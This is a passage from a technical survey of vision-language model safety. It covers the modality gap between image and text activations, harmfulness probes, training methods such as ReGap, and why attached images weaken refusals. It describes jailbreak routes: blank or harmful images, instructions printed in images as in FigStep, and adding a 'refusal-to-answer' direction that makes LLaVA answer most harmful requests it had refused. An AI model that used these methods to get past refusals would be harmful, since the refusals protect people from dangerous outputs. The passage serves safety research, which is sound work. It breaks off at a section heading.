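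They also trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of image and text activations at five layers between 8 and 24. Human raters judged whether the images and text that activated each feature had the same meaning. Features whose images and text matched were more common in later layers. If the conclusion about layer 12 is right, image tokens become more like text mostly after the model has finished using them.

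### Concepts that match from the first layer

Two studies from early 2026 found much earlier matches. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) generated images from word activations in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took its activation at a chosen layer and subtracted the average activation for 100 assorted words. From each image token's activation, they subtracted the average activation for a plain gray image, then took a weighted average of the results. Starting from a gray image, they adjusted the pixels until this weighted average pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. If GPT-5 could recognize Jupiter in the finished image, the two directions must have matched in a meaningful way.

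When told the category, GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the layer 1 images for animals and activities, 70% for seasons and 30% for celebrations. Guessing among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without being told the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. It failed to recognize images for famous people, nationalities and tasks for a language model at every layer.

Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly by layers 25 and 30. InternVL 3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such drop, so the drop may be specific to Gemma 3. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the search through possible images may not have found a good one. Wybitul and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on alignment.

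A simpler test used 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges, with white noise as a control. Even after centering, the similarity between words and images varied widely between layers and was sometimes negative. Around layers 15 to 22 of Gemma 3, the words "apple" and "orange" were both more similar to white noise than to the photographs of either fruit. But in earlier and later layers, each word was reliably more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In InternVL 3, this was also true in the middle layers.

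In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored activations from eight layers. For each image token, they retrieved the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity, from any layer, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the five corresponding words fitted the picture. Across 15 models, 68% of image tokens had a fitting word, compared with 24% when the researchers instead applied the unembedding matrix to the image tokens.

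The researchers trained nine of the 15 models themselves, adjusting only the projector, and the other six were released models. Among the released models, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B averaged 86% and 78%, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 55% to 62%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33% to 35%. The captions may also make the method look better than it is, because they all describe pictures, so even a poor match will be a word for something visible.

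The most useful result concerns depth. Image tokens in the earliest layers, and even at the input, were usually closest to text activations from layers 8 to 16. This makes sense, because an image token has already been through a vision encoder, while the first layers of a language model have barely begun to combine words into meanings. (Layers 8 and 16 were adjacent in the stored set, so the range is approximate.)

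A mismatch between layers could explain some of the disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens with text from the same layer, and one of the text directions that failed in Rajaram and colleagues' study also came from the same layer. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text at layer 8 or 16, both comparisons would miss the resemblance. One could test this by adding a text direction from a middle layer to image tokens at an early layer.

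### How much the image tokens themselves change

The gap within a layer can narrow because image tokens change or because text tokens do. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) compared image tokens between successive layers of PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. Across 100 pictures, the image tokens hardly changed in layers 1 to 10 and changed somewhat more in layers 11 to 18, where the similarity between successive layers fell to about 0.91. Text tokens changed abruptly at layer 7, while image tokens did not.

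They also copied activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 34.23 for text activations and 0.20 for image activations. They take this as proof that image tokens undergo little transformation. The divergence for image activations would also be low if the last layers made little use of image tokens, as Rajaram and colleagues' results suggest for LLaVA-NeXT.

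Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the modality gap to this difference in starting points. They suggest that image tokens arrive with their meaning already formed, so early layers focus on building meaning from text, and the model retrieves the visual information only near the end. When they replaced selected image tokens at the input with similar text tokens, those positions received more attention. But a text vector among 1,024 image tokens might receive more attention just because it is unusual.

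The evidence for late retrieval is also weak. The average attention from the final token to each image token was between 0.0002 and 0.0009 in most layers and peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, compared with about 0.005 for each text token. With 1,024 image tokens, even 0.0002 each would add up to a fifth of all attention, so the final token was already attending to the image in early layers. At the peak, the total would exceed 100%, which is impossible, so either the peak figure or the number of tokens must be wrong.

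Whether image tokens come to resemble text also depends on how the image enters the model. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained models of different designs on the same data. One design placed image tokens in the input sequence, as LLaVA does, while the others gave each layer its own projection of the vision encoder's output. They then used PCA to reduce image and text activations in a model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B to three dimensions. With image tokens in the input sequence, the two modalities formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the final layers. They stayed separate throughout the model when each layer had its own projection.

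Even so, the better of the designs with fresh projections was close behind the ordinary one on most benchmarks, although it did worse on video and on reading text in images. A model can therefore use images fairly well even when their vectors never merge with text. Krojer and colleagues also found that, with a SigLIP encoder and Llama 3, the unembedding matrix yielded few fitting words for image tokens at any layer, yet captions from their models with CLIP or SigLIP encoders scored an average of 6.8 out of 10.

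### Which measure matters for a harmfulness probe

The table compares the main studies. Layer numbers from different models aren't directly comparable, since the models differ in depth.

| Study | Model | Position | Measure | Where images resemble text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Vicuna-7B with added encoders | Average over image tokens; best-matching single token | Cosine similarity with text tokens | Averages stay apart; best matches rise in the middle layers and peak in deep ones |
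| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers | Every image token | Error, sparsity and feature match of text autoencoders | From about layer 18 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Average over image tokens for probes; every image token for edits | Image-trained probes; edits with text directions; shared features | Classes readable throughout; text directions fail; shared features increase from layer 8 to 24 |
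| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 34 layers | Weighted average of centered image tokens | Recognizable image made from a centered word direction | Layers 1–10 for some concepts; little at 15–20; partial recovery at 25–30 |
| Krojer and colleagues | 15 models | Single image tokens | Nearest text activations from any layer | All layers; early image tokens resemble text from layers 8–16 |
| Kravets and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B; Llama-3.1-8B | Every image token | As in Venhoff and colleagues | Late in Gemma; never in Llama; from the first layer if trained for it |
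| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B with added encoder | Image tokens, or the projected image vectors at each layer | Overlap after PCA | Final layers if images are in the sequence; otherwise never |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B, 18 layers | Every image token | Change from one layer to the next | Not measured directly; tokens change little in layers 1–10 and more in 11–18 |

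None of these measures is the one that determines whether a text probe works on images. For a linear probe with weights $w$, what matters is how far apart harmful and harmless images are along $w$. If $\delta$ is the average activation of harmful images minus that of harmless images, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of image scores within each class, the separation is

$$d = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sigma_w}.$$

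This formula doesn't include the distance between images and text. In the invented example, a probe that separates dogs from cats with weights (0, 1, −1) gives +1 for the dog and −1 for the cat, whether it reads the word or the photograph, although each photograph is 10 units from its word. If the first weight were 0.5, both photographs would score 5 points higher, so the threshold would be wrong for them, though the dog photograph would still rank above the cat photograph. Training on text does little to prevent such a weight, because all the words have the same first coordinate.

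Narrow cones and high reconstruction error are therefore weak evidence that a text probe will rank images badly, since they may reflect only an offset. Nearest neighbors are somewhat more informative because they depend on content. But they also depend on the whole vector, so tokens from harmful and harmless images could have the right neighbors and still score the same along $w$.

The centered directions in Wybitul and colleagues' study are the closest to what a probe uses. Subtracting a gray image's activation is a form of re-centering, and comparing images of apples and oranges tests whether a text direction ranks images correctly. The results suggest that re-centering could make some text directions usable on image tokens from the first layers, but not necessarily in Gemma 3's middle layers. The text directions that failed in LLaVA-NeXT are a reason for caution, though they failed at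 changing descriptions, not at ranking images.

All these comparisons use activations at the image's own positions. A probe at the last token gets image information only through attention, which may change its form. Shukor and Cord found that, within a layer, image and text vectors were most similar just after the attention step, before the result was added back to the running activation. The information passed on from an image token could therefore be more text-like than the token's own activation.

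### Whether the meaning arrives too late for refusal

Late alignment suggests a simple explanation for weak refusals. Suppose a mechanism learned from text detects harm at the refusal layers, which Xu and colleagues located by the rise of "sorry" and similar words. If image tokens take on a text-like form only after those layers, the mechanism can't detect the harm in an image in time to trigger a refusal.

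Shanbhag and colleagues cite a similar explanation for factual errors. To answer a question about a person in a photograph, a model must first identify the person and then recall the fact. Earlier work found that models identified the person too late for the layers that recall facts to use the result. Refusal could fail in the same way, though possibly at different layers.

The best evidence for the timing argument in a safety setting comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that adding the caption's activation to the image tokens restored the most refusals when done at the refusal layers. But the caption described the harm, so adding it would have restored refusals whether the image's own meaning emerged late or not at all. The delayed refusal signals in *HiddenDetect* also fit the argument, but they have the same problem of indirect wording noted earlier.

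Among the general studies, Rajaram and colleagues' results support it best. In LLaVA-NeXT, shared features became more common after the layers where image tokens seemed to matter most. Late alignment at the image tokens would then have little effect on the last token, where the reply begins. Venhoff and colleagues found a transition at layer 18 of 26, which also fits if Gemma's refusal layers come earlier, but the study did not test this.

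If image tokens at the input already resemble text from layers 8 to 16, their meaning is present before any plausible refusal layer. A refusal mechanism might still fail to detect that meaning because of an offset or a wrong direction, but not because the meaning arrives too late. In Gemma 3, however, the match was good in early layers but poor at layers 15 and 20, so a refusal mechanism in those later layers could miss a harmful picture.

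Several results from earlier experiments are also hard to explain by timing:

- With a blank image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered many harmful written requests that it otherwise refused. The harm was in ordinary text tokens, which were not late.
- Li and colleagues' ten models refused requests written inside an image more often than harmful scenes, so lateness would have to affect scenes more than printed words. This is possible, since Wybitul and colleagues found that some of their synthesized images contained legible words from layer 1, but nobody has compared the two directly.
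- In the grenade example, reweighting the image tokens was enough to produce a refusal, without supplying a text-like version of them any earlier.

The timing argument may therefore explain some failures on harmful pictures in some models, but it can't be a general account of why images weaken refusals.

Kravets and colleagues' constrained training produces pairs of models with the same frozen language model. Image tokens fit the text autoencoder from the first layer in one model and late or never in the other. Comparing refusals within these pairs would be a fairly direct test of whether this timing matters. If it does, the early-aligned model should refuse more harmful pictures without refusing more harmless ones. The researchers compared the models on ordinary visual tasks and did not report refusals.

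### Why a match for ordinary concepts may not extend to harm

Even if a model represented a picture of a grenade and the word "grenade" identically, a text probe might get no useful signal from the picture, because the word also appears in harmless contexts such as museum catalogs and history lessons. Most text probes are trained on requests, so their direction may depend partly on the intention to cause harm, which a photograph of an object doesn't express. Image tokens that come before the question would lack that part of the signal.

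Harm is also more abstract than most categories that aligned early. Wybitul and colleagues found matches for many animals but no nationalities, although their method may have missed some. An average over many concepts can hide failures on the few that matter for safety.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give a more general reason to expect uneven alignment. They asked whether a linear map could convert concepts between separately trained vision and language models. Such a map exists only if every linear relation among the concepts in one model also holds in the other. If a zebra is a horse plus stripes in the vision model, it must also be one in the language model. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" on 746 concepts. Every language model ranked the right answer in its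 top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. So no linear map could match every concept, and a projector may align some concepts well and others badly.

They also found that a vision-language model could fail to recognize a concept that both its vision encoder and its language model had learned, if the concept was missing from the image-text pairs used to connect them. If developers remove violent or sexual pictures from that data, the concepts most relevant to a harmfulness probe could be among the worst aligned.

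But a general mismatch doesn't prove a mismatch for harm either. A probe needs only one direction to carry over from text to images, which can happen even when no single map works for every concept. In the one example related to harm, Kravets and colleagues asked a model whether the dog in a picture was safe to approach, and it said yes. After they added the text feature for danger to the image tokens covering the dog, it said no. This is encouraging, but it was a single picture in a model trained to align images with text features, and the researchers added the danger feature themselves. The result shows that such a model can respond to a text direction for danger at its image tokens, but not that a picture of a dangerous dog would activate that direction.

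## Whether models with a larger gap are less safe

If the gap between image and text activations weakens refusals, models with a larger gap should give more unsafe replies. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the gap with the rate of unsafe replies across several models, then training new models with a smaller gap to see whether they were safer.

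### Measuring the gap

Their measure is the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, had introduced to judge how well training has connected a vision encoder to a language model. At each layer $k$, one pools the image tokens from many inputs into one cloud of points and the text tokens into another, and computes the distance between the two distributions:

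$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k}\Big[\lVert \mu_{v,k}-\mu_{t,k}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{v,k}+\Sigma_{t,k}-2(\Sigma_{v,k}\Sigma_{t,k})^{1/2}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_{v,k}$ and $\mu_{t,k}$ are the average image token and the average text token, and the covariance matrices $\Sigma$ describe how each type of token spreads around its average. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second is zero if both types have the same spread. Before this calculation, one rescales all tokens at a layer by the same factor, so that text tokens have an average length of 1, and removes outliers.

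Because the sum comes before the logarithm, the layers with the largest distances dominate the result. Huang and colleagues found that these were the first several layers in most models.

They also found that MIR hardly depends on content. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was nearly the same for pictures of people, art, landscapes and printed text, and barely changed when they replaced the pictures' captions with unrelated news articles. This stability is useful in a measure of training quality, but it means MIR contains almost no information about whether a model distinguishes harmful images from harmless ones. MIR also describes image and text tokens at their own positions, not the last token.

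### The correlation across models

To measure safety, Yang and colleagues used 750 harmful written prompts from HADES, each with a matching picture from Google's image search. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. The correlation between MIR and the unsafe rate was 0.71 when they measured MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 when they measured it after pretraining, which trains only the projector. The two MIR values had a correlation of 0.93, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the gap arises in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

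These correlations are high, but they come from very few models. The paper refers to five models but names four, and its appendix lists MIR values for four versions of LLaVA-1.5, for ShareGPT4V, and for what appears to be the researchers' own low-gap model. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 with five models or about 0.81 with six, so neither 0.71 nor 0.78 is significant.

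The models aren't independent either. The two 7B versions of LLaVA share one pretrained projector, and so do the two 13B versions, so the pretraining correlation uses even fewer distinct values. The 13B versions have a smaller gap than the 7B versions, but they also have a larger language model. In Liu and colleagues' blank-image experiment, the 13B model was already somewhat safer without any image, so its size could explain some of the pattern.

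The LLaVA values also show that fine-tuning can change the gap considerably. Both 7B versions had an MIR of 3.35 after pretraining. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 3.09, while LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, raised it to 3.81.

### Training with a smaller gap

The stronger test is an intervention called ReGap. During pretraining, the projector normally learns only from the loss for predicting captions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$. ReGap adds a penalty on the squared distance between every image token $f^v_a$ and every token $f^t_b$ of the caption:

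$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f^v_a - f^t_b\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}.$$

The penalty is initially much larger than the caption loss, so a warm-up phase sets $\alpha$ to bring the two to the same size, after which $\alpha$ stays fixed. Yang and colleagues didn't use MIR itself as the penalty because its matrix square root is slow to compute and numerically unstable.

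The penalty applies at the language model's input because that is the projector's direct output. In ordinary LLaVA, the distances there between image and text tokens were more than 30 times those between text tokens.

Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as fine-grained matching, but it doesn't pair any part of the picture with any particular word. If $\bar t$ is the average of the caption's tokens, the penalty is equal to

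$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\lVert f^v_a - \bar t\,\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the spread of the caption's own tokens, which the projector can't change. The penalty therefore pulls every image token toward the same point. On its own it would make all of them identical, and only the caption loss keeps them different. ReGap mainly removes an offset and shrinks the cloud of image tokens. (Xu and colleagues' TGA also used the caption's average, but it aligned directions at every layer.)

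A coarse correction like this may suit the pretraining stage, where it acts. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the usual pretraining data gives most of the benefit, and concluded that this stage mainly moves image features into a range the language model can use, without teaching detailed links between pictures and words.

Some of ReGap's effect could also come from shortening the image token vectors. Each layer adds its update to the running vector, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A control that only rescaled image tokens to the length of text tokens would show how much of the effect comes from length.

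### Effects on unsafe replies

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B to compare ReGap with MoCa and SimCLIP. MoCa, from Huang and colleagues' paper, is a module that adjusts image tokens at every layer to lower MIR. SimCLIP is a vision encoder trained to resist adversarial changes to images. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Test set | Where the harm is | No defense | ReGap | MoCa | SimCLIP | SimCLIP + ReGap |
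|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated picture | Text | 68.1 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 60.6 | 47.3 |
| HADES, adversarial picture | Text | 59.1 | 48.0 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| HADES, web picture | Text | 68.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 38.5 |
| MM-SafetyBench, illustration | Picture | 31.4 | 29.8 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed words | Picture | 30.4 | 25.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | Picture | 36.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 29.5 |
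| FigStep | Picture | 59.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 44.0 |

The reported reduction of "up to 16.3%" is the fall in unsafe replies from 68.3% to 52.0% with web pictures. This is a drop in percentage points, although the paper calls it relative; the relative reduction is 24%. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, gave unsafe replies to 26.1% of the HADES prompts without pictures, so ReGap removed about two fifths of the increase over that rate with web pictures and about an eighth with generated pictures.

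ReGap lowered the unsafe rate by an average of 10.8 points on the three HADES sets and 1.6 points on the other four. A smaller gap therefore helped this model refuse harmful text that came with a picture, but did little when the harmful content was in the picture itself. The appendix lists an MIR of 1.85 after fine-tuning for what appears to be the ReGap model, compared with 3.81 for ordinary LLaVA. If the logarithm is natural, the summed distance fell by a factor of about seven, yet the unsafe rate on FigStep hardly changed. The size of the gap therefore can't be what makes LLaVA follow harmful instructions printed in an image.

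MoCa raises a similar doubt. Huang and colleagues designed it to lower MIR, and it does, but it changed the unsafe rate by less than 3 points in either direction on six of the seven test sets. The rate fell sharply, by 17.5 points, only on the set with web pictures. The original correlation also came from that set, so the choice of test set may have made the link between gap and safety look more general than it is.

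ReGap helped more in two other models. In ShareGPT4V, which Yang and colleagues trained on a quarter of its usual data, the average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and the rate on FigStep also fell, from 46.9% to 35.1%. In MiniGPT-4, the average over the HADES sets fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. That model couldn't follow the instructions in the other benchmarks, possibly because some of its training data was missing. This makes its large improvement harder to trust, although the researchers checked by hand that its replies were reasonable.

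### Adding ReGap to other defenses

The paper's second headline figure, an improvement of up to 18.2% when ReGap is added to another defense, is also in percentage points. It matches the drop from 56.2% to 38.0% for RobustCLIP, another hardened encoder, with web pictures. SimCLIP improved by 18.3 points on the same set.

On FigStep, which puts instructions in images as printed text, ReGap alone lowered the unsafe rate by 0.2 points and SimCLIP alone by 2.2, but together they lowered it by 15. This may be because the combined model reads printed text less well and so can't follow the instructions. A text-reading benchmark would test this, but the utility tables cover only ReGap on its own.

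The best combination Yang and colleagues tested averaged 33.5% unsafe replies, while Vicuna-7B averaged 12.4% on text. These results don't support their claim that the combinations make vision-language models about as safe as text-only ones on every benchmark.

They also tested Liu and colleagues' CMRM, which corrects activations for the effect of a meaningless image while the model is running. Its average of 45.2% was close to ReGap's 44.8%. Both methods reduce the effect of an image's mere presence, and both improved results on HADES but made them slightly worse on FigStep, where the image carried the harm.

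### Utility and the choice of layer

ReGap lowered LLaVA's scores on eight of ten benchmarks of ordinary performance, mostly by small amounts. The largest drop was in reading text in pictures, from 58.2 to 55.6. The reported average fell from 49.6 to 48.5, but the ten listed scores average about 47 before and 46.5 after. None of the ten benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing more in general. Training with ReGap took about 5% longer.

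The researchers also tried the penalty in other places, again measuring unsafe replies on HADES.

| Where the penalty applied | Web picture | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Input, during pretraining | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| First three layers | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Last layer | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| During fine-tuning | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Penalizing deeper layers helped by about 5 points with web pictures and not at all with generated ones. During fine-tuning, the penalty sometimes made the model collapse and produce nothing useful. These results could mean that a small gap is not enough for safety, because if it were, closing the gap at layers nearer to the reply might be expected to work at least as well. They could also mean that the penalty was harder to satisfy at those layers, which the projector can influence only indirectly, through a frozen language model. Penalizing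 a random subset of the 576 image tokens worked less well than penalizing all of them.

These experiments measured the models' replies and did not include a harmfulness probe, so ReGap's effect on a probe's threshold or ranking is unknown. Removing the offset at the input could bring a text probe's threshold closer to the correct one for images.

### Later tests of the same idea

No later study appears to have repeated the correlation across a larger set of models, but two from 2026 tested related claims within models. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger shift away from text was associated with weaker separation along a refusal direction and more successful attacks. Counteracting the shift by a fixed amount restored the separation and made the models safer. The paper's own method, which works while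 the model is running, is also called ReGap. This separation is closer to what a probe needs than MIR is. If the correction was the same for every input, it couldn't have changed a linear probe's ranking of inputs at the layer where it was applied, so the separation must have recovered in later layers.

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, estimated the main directions in which a blank image shifts the last-token activation at the final layer, then removed those directions from the activations. The attack success rate on HADES fell from 39.06% to 5.48%, compared with 32.30% for CMRM, and scores on two ordinary benchmarks rose. They argue that the direction of the shift matters more than its size, because the size varies between inputs. But an edit at the final layer could make refusal words more likely without changing how the model represents the request.

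Newer models often lose little safety when a request comes with an image, so there is little for a gap to explain. Li and colleagues, in their study of safety neurons, also gave ten models 472 openly harmful requests, with and without images. Adding a blank image changed refusal rates by between −7.4 and +10.0 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B refused 94.5% of the requests without an image and 99.5% with a harmful one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the clearest loss, refusing 90.7% without an image and 76.9% with a harmful one. These models may have small gaps, or safety training with images may have made the gap matter less. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include the size of each model's gap.

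Newer models can also be less safe with images. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compared models' safety scores on the same queries with images and as text alone. With images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 8.9 points lower and the newer Ovis2.5-9B scored 13.8 points lower, but MiniCPM-4.5 scored 4.7 points higher.

Even a perfect match between modalities would make a model only as safe with other inputs as it is with text. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that text jailbreaks also worked when spoken to models that align speech closely with text.

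### Models trained on images from the start

Yang and colleagues' models all connect an already trained language model to a separate vision encoder. A model that learns from images and text together from the start might have a smaller gap. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that the gap disappears at the input if a model converts images into discrete tokens and looks them up in the same embedding table as words.

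A model trained from scratch on images and text can have a larger modality gap than one built on a finished language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which were both trained from scratch on discrete image and text tokens. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text activations stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, which was built on a finished language model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When image and text tokens share an embedding table, their vectors come from the same source, but nothing forces the image vectors to lie near the text vectors.

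Chameleon and Emu3 still performed well on questions about images. Much of the visual information reached the text through a single token, the end-of-image marker. In Chameleon, that marker received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image in layers 2 to 6, and blocking access to it sharply reduced performance. Such a model could have a very high MIR because of its hundreds of other image tokens, even if a text-trained refusal mechanism could easily use the one token that matters most to the reply.

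## Harm that the model recognizes but does not refuse

Wei and colleagues argue that adding an image to a harmful request moves the last-token activation from a state that leads to refusal into a separate state, in which the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. They call this the recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. Zou and colleagues' term "safety perception distortion" implies instead that the image makes the request look safe to the model.

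They direct it against two papers, the one by Zou and colleagues and an earlier one, *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). *The VLLM Safety Paradox* concluded that vision-language models can't tell safe inputs from unsafe ones once an image is present.

### Why they keep the harm in the text

Benchmarks that put the harm in an image usually reword the prompt too, so a harmful reply could be due to the image or to the milder wording. The image may also fail to convey an abstract harm such as fraud. Wei and colleagues therefore keep the harmful request in text and add an image. They compare the replies with those to the same prompt without the image, so any difference must come from the image.

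Wei and colleagues therefore keep the harmful request as text and add an image. They compare the model's replies to the same prompt with and without the image, so any difference must come from the image.

This criticism of earlier work doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' work well. Their dataset pairs each safe photograph with one harmful and one harmless written instruction, so for those photographs the harm is explicit in the text. In plots of last-layer activations from three LLaVA models, harmful and harmless instructions formed distinct groups when the models received only text, but the groups overlapped when the models also received images.

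The overlap may be due to how Guo and colleagues measured it. For inputs with images, they averaged the activations of all text and image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, a 30-token instruction would contribute only about 5% of that average. A harmful and a harmless instruction about the same picture could therefore have nearly the same average even if their last-token activations were easy to tell apart.

### Three groups of activations

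Wei and colleagues collected last-token activations for 3,000 ordinary questions about pictures and 7,290 harmful requests with images, then divided the harmful requests by whether the model refused or answered. In a plot of layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. The answered harmful requests were close to their own average and much farther from the other two groups.

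In the middle and deep layers, linear probes trained to sort inputs into the three groups had near-perfect F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. The results for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B were similar.

Refused and answered requests would separate in the deep layers anyway, because their replies begin differently. Differences in topic may also contribute to the separation, since the harmful set includes categories of requests that models tend to answer even when they are given as plain text.

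The more important comparison is between harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones. The model answers both, so their activations should overlap if the image hid the harm. They don't, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view that images prevent the model from recognizing harm.

But the two groups differ in more than harm. The harmless questions came from LLaVA's own training data and ask about ordinary photographs, while the harmful prompts come from safety benchmarks, so a probe could separate them by style or vocabulary. Balani and Panda found that near-perfect scores can collapse when the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones, and this experiment has no such harmless examples. The experiment shows that the model still represents some difference between the prompts after an image is added, but not that the difference is harm.

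### Warnings in harmful answers

The second piece of evidence is that many of the harmful answers also contained a safety warning, such as a statement that the activity is illegal or unethical. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognized the harm.

They identified warnings with a list of words and phrases. Some are fairly specific, such as "illegal" and "unethical", but the list also includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless answers. The rate of these phrases in replies to harmless questions would have been a useful baseline.

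The list comes mainly from Zou and colleagues, who treated similar phrases as signs of refusal. The same reply could therefore count as a refusal in their paper and as recognizing the harm but answering anyway in the other.

A warning also doesn't show when the model recognized the harm. In the paper's full example, the model gives the steps and then adds that hacking is illegal. By then, its input includes its own reply as well as the prompt, so it may have recognized the harm only after it started answering. This matters most when the harm appears only in the picture, because the reply may be the first text that names the activity.

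An example from *The Uncontrolled Variable* suggests that adding an image can remove a model's warnings. Asked for help with a phishing message, LLaVA-1.5-7B called the request illegal and unethical before answering it. With a blank image attached, it gave a detailed guide without first warning the user. The paper interprets this as the image removing the safety framing without changing what the model knows, but had no access to activations to test this. If warnings are evidence of recognition, their disappearance should count as some evidence against it. Comparing the rate of warnings with and without an image over many requests would help show whether the effect is consistent.

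### The direction from refusing to answering

An image changes the last-token activation in many ways, most of them unrelated to safety. To isolate the relevant part, Wei and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer,

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{\mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}}{\big\lVert \mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}\big\rVert},$$

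where both averages are over harmful requests with images. They then measured how far the image-induced shift goes in this direction:

$$a^{(l)} = \big(h^{(l)}_{\text{img}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{text}}\big)\cdot d^{(l)}.$$

Here $h_{\text{text}}$ is the activation for the same prompt without the image. They call $a$ the jailbreak-related shift. Zou and colleagues' direction runs from harmful text to harmless text, so it mixes harm with refusal. The inputs at both ends of $d$ are harmful, so it measures refusal more cleanly.

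Dividing $a$ by the length of the whole shift gives a cosine similarity. In the middle and deep layers, this similarity tended to be above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Refused requests had smaller values than answered ones.

Part of this result follows from the definition of $a$, which measures movement from the refused group toward the answered group. If a model refuses a request without an image and answers it with one, its activation has probably moved that way. The direction's transfer to new data is more informative. Nine directions computed from three datasets and three types of image all had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7 at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

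The best evidence that the direction affects refusal comes from an intervention. The researchers took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and added a multiple of $d$ to the activations, without changing the image or the text. The model then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of the requests, depending on the multiple. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, it answered at most 1.6%.

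A similar direction exists in text-only models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed the difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model answered and those it refused. Adding this difference to the activations caused the model to answer 20% to 70% of the prompts it had refused. An image may therefore be only one of several things that can move a model toward answering harmful requests.

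### More visible harm and a larger shift

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the image matters by adding different amounts of noise to generated illustrations of harmful requests, from pure noise to 25% noise. With less noise, the shift along $d$ was larger and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered more of the requests.

They attribute this to harmful visual information, but reducing the noise makes everything in the picture clearer, whether harmful or not. Repeating the experiment with harmless pictures would show whether any recognizable picture has this effect.

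A second test suggests that the picture's relevance matters. For each request, the researchers used CLIP to rank five illustrations by how closely they matched the text. Closer matches were associated with larger shifts and more harmful answers, even though the written request stayed the same. A relevant picture may lead the model to treat the request as an ordinary question about an image. Li and colleagues observed something similar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model refused a request as text but answered it when given a harmful picture, it explicitly mentioned the picture before complying in about half the cases.

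These results complicate the claim that models recognize harm in pictures. If a clearer picture of something harmful gave the model another reason to refuse, refusals should have increased, but they did not. The model may have recognized the pictured harm without this affecting its decision, or it may have recognized what the picture showed but not that it was harmful.

### Removing the shift with JRS-Rem

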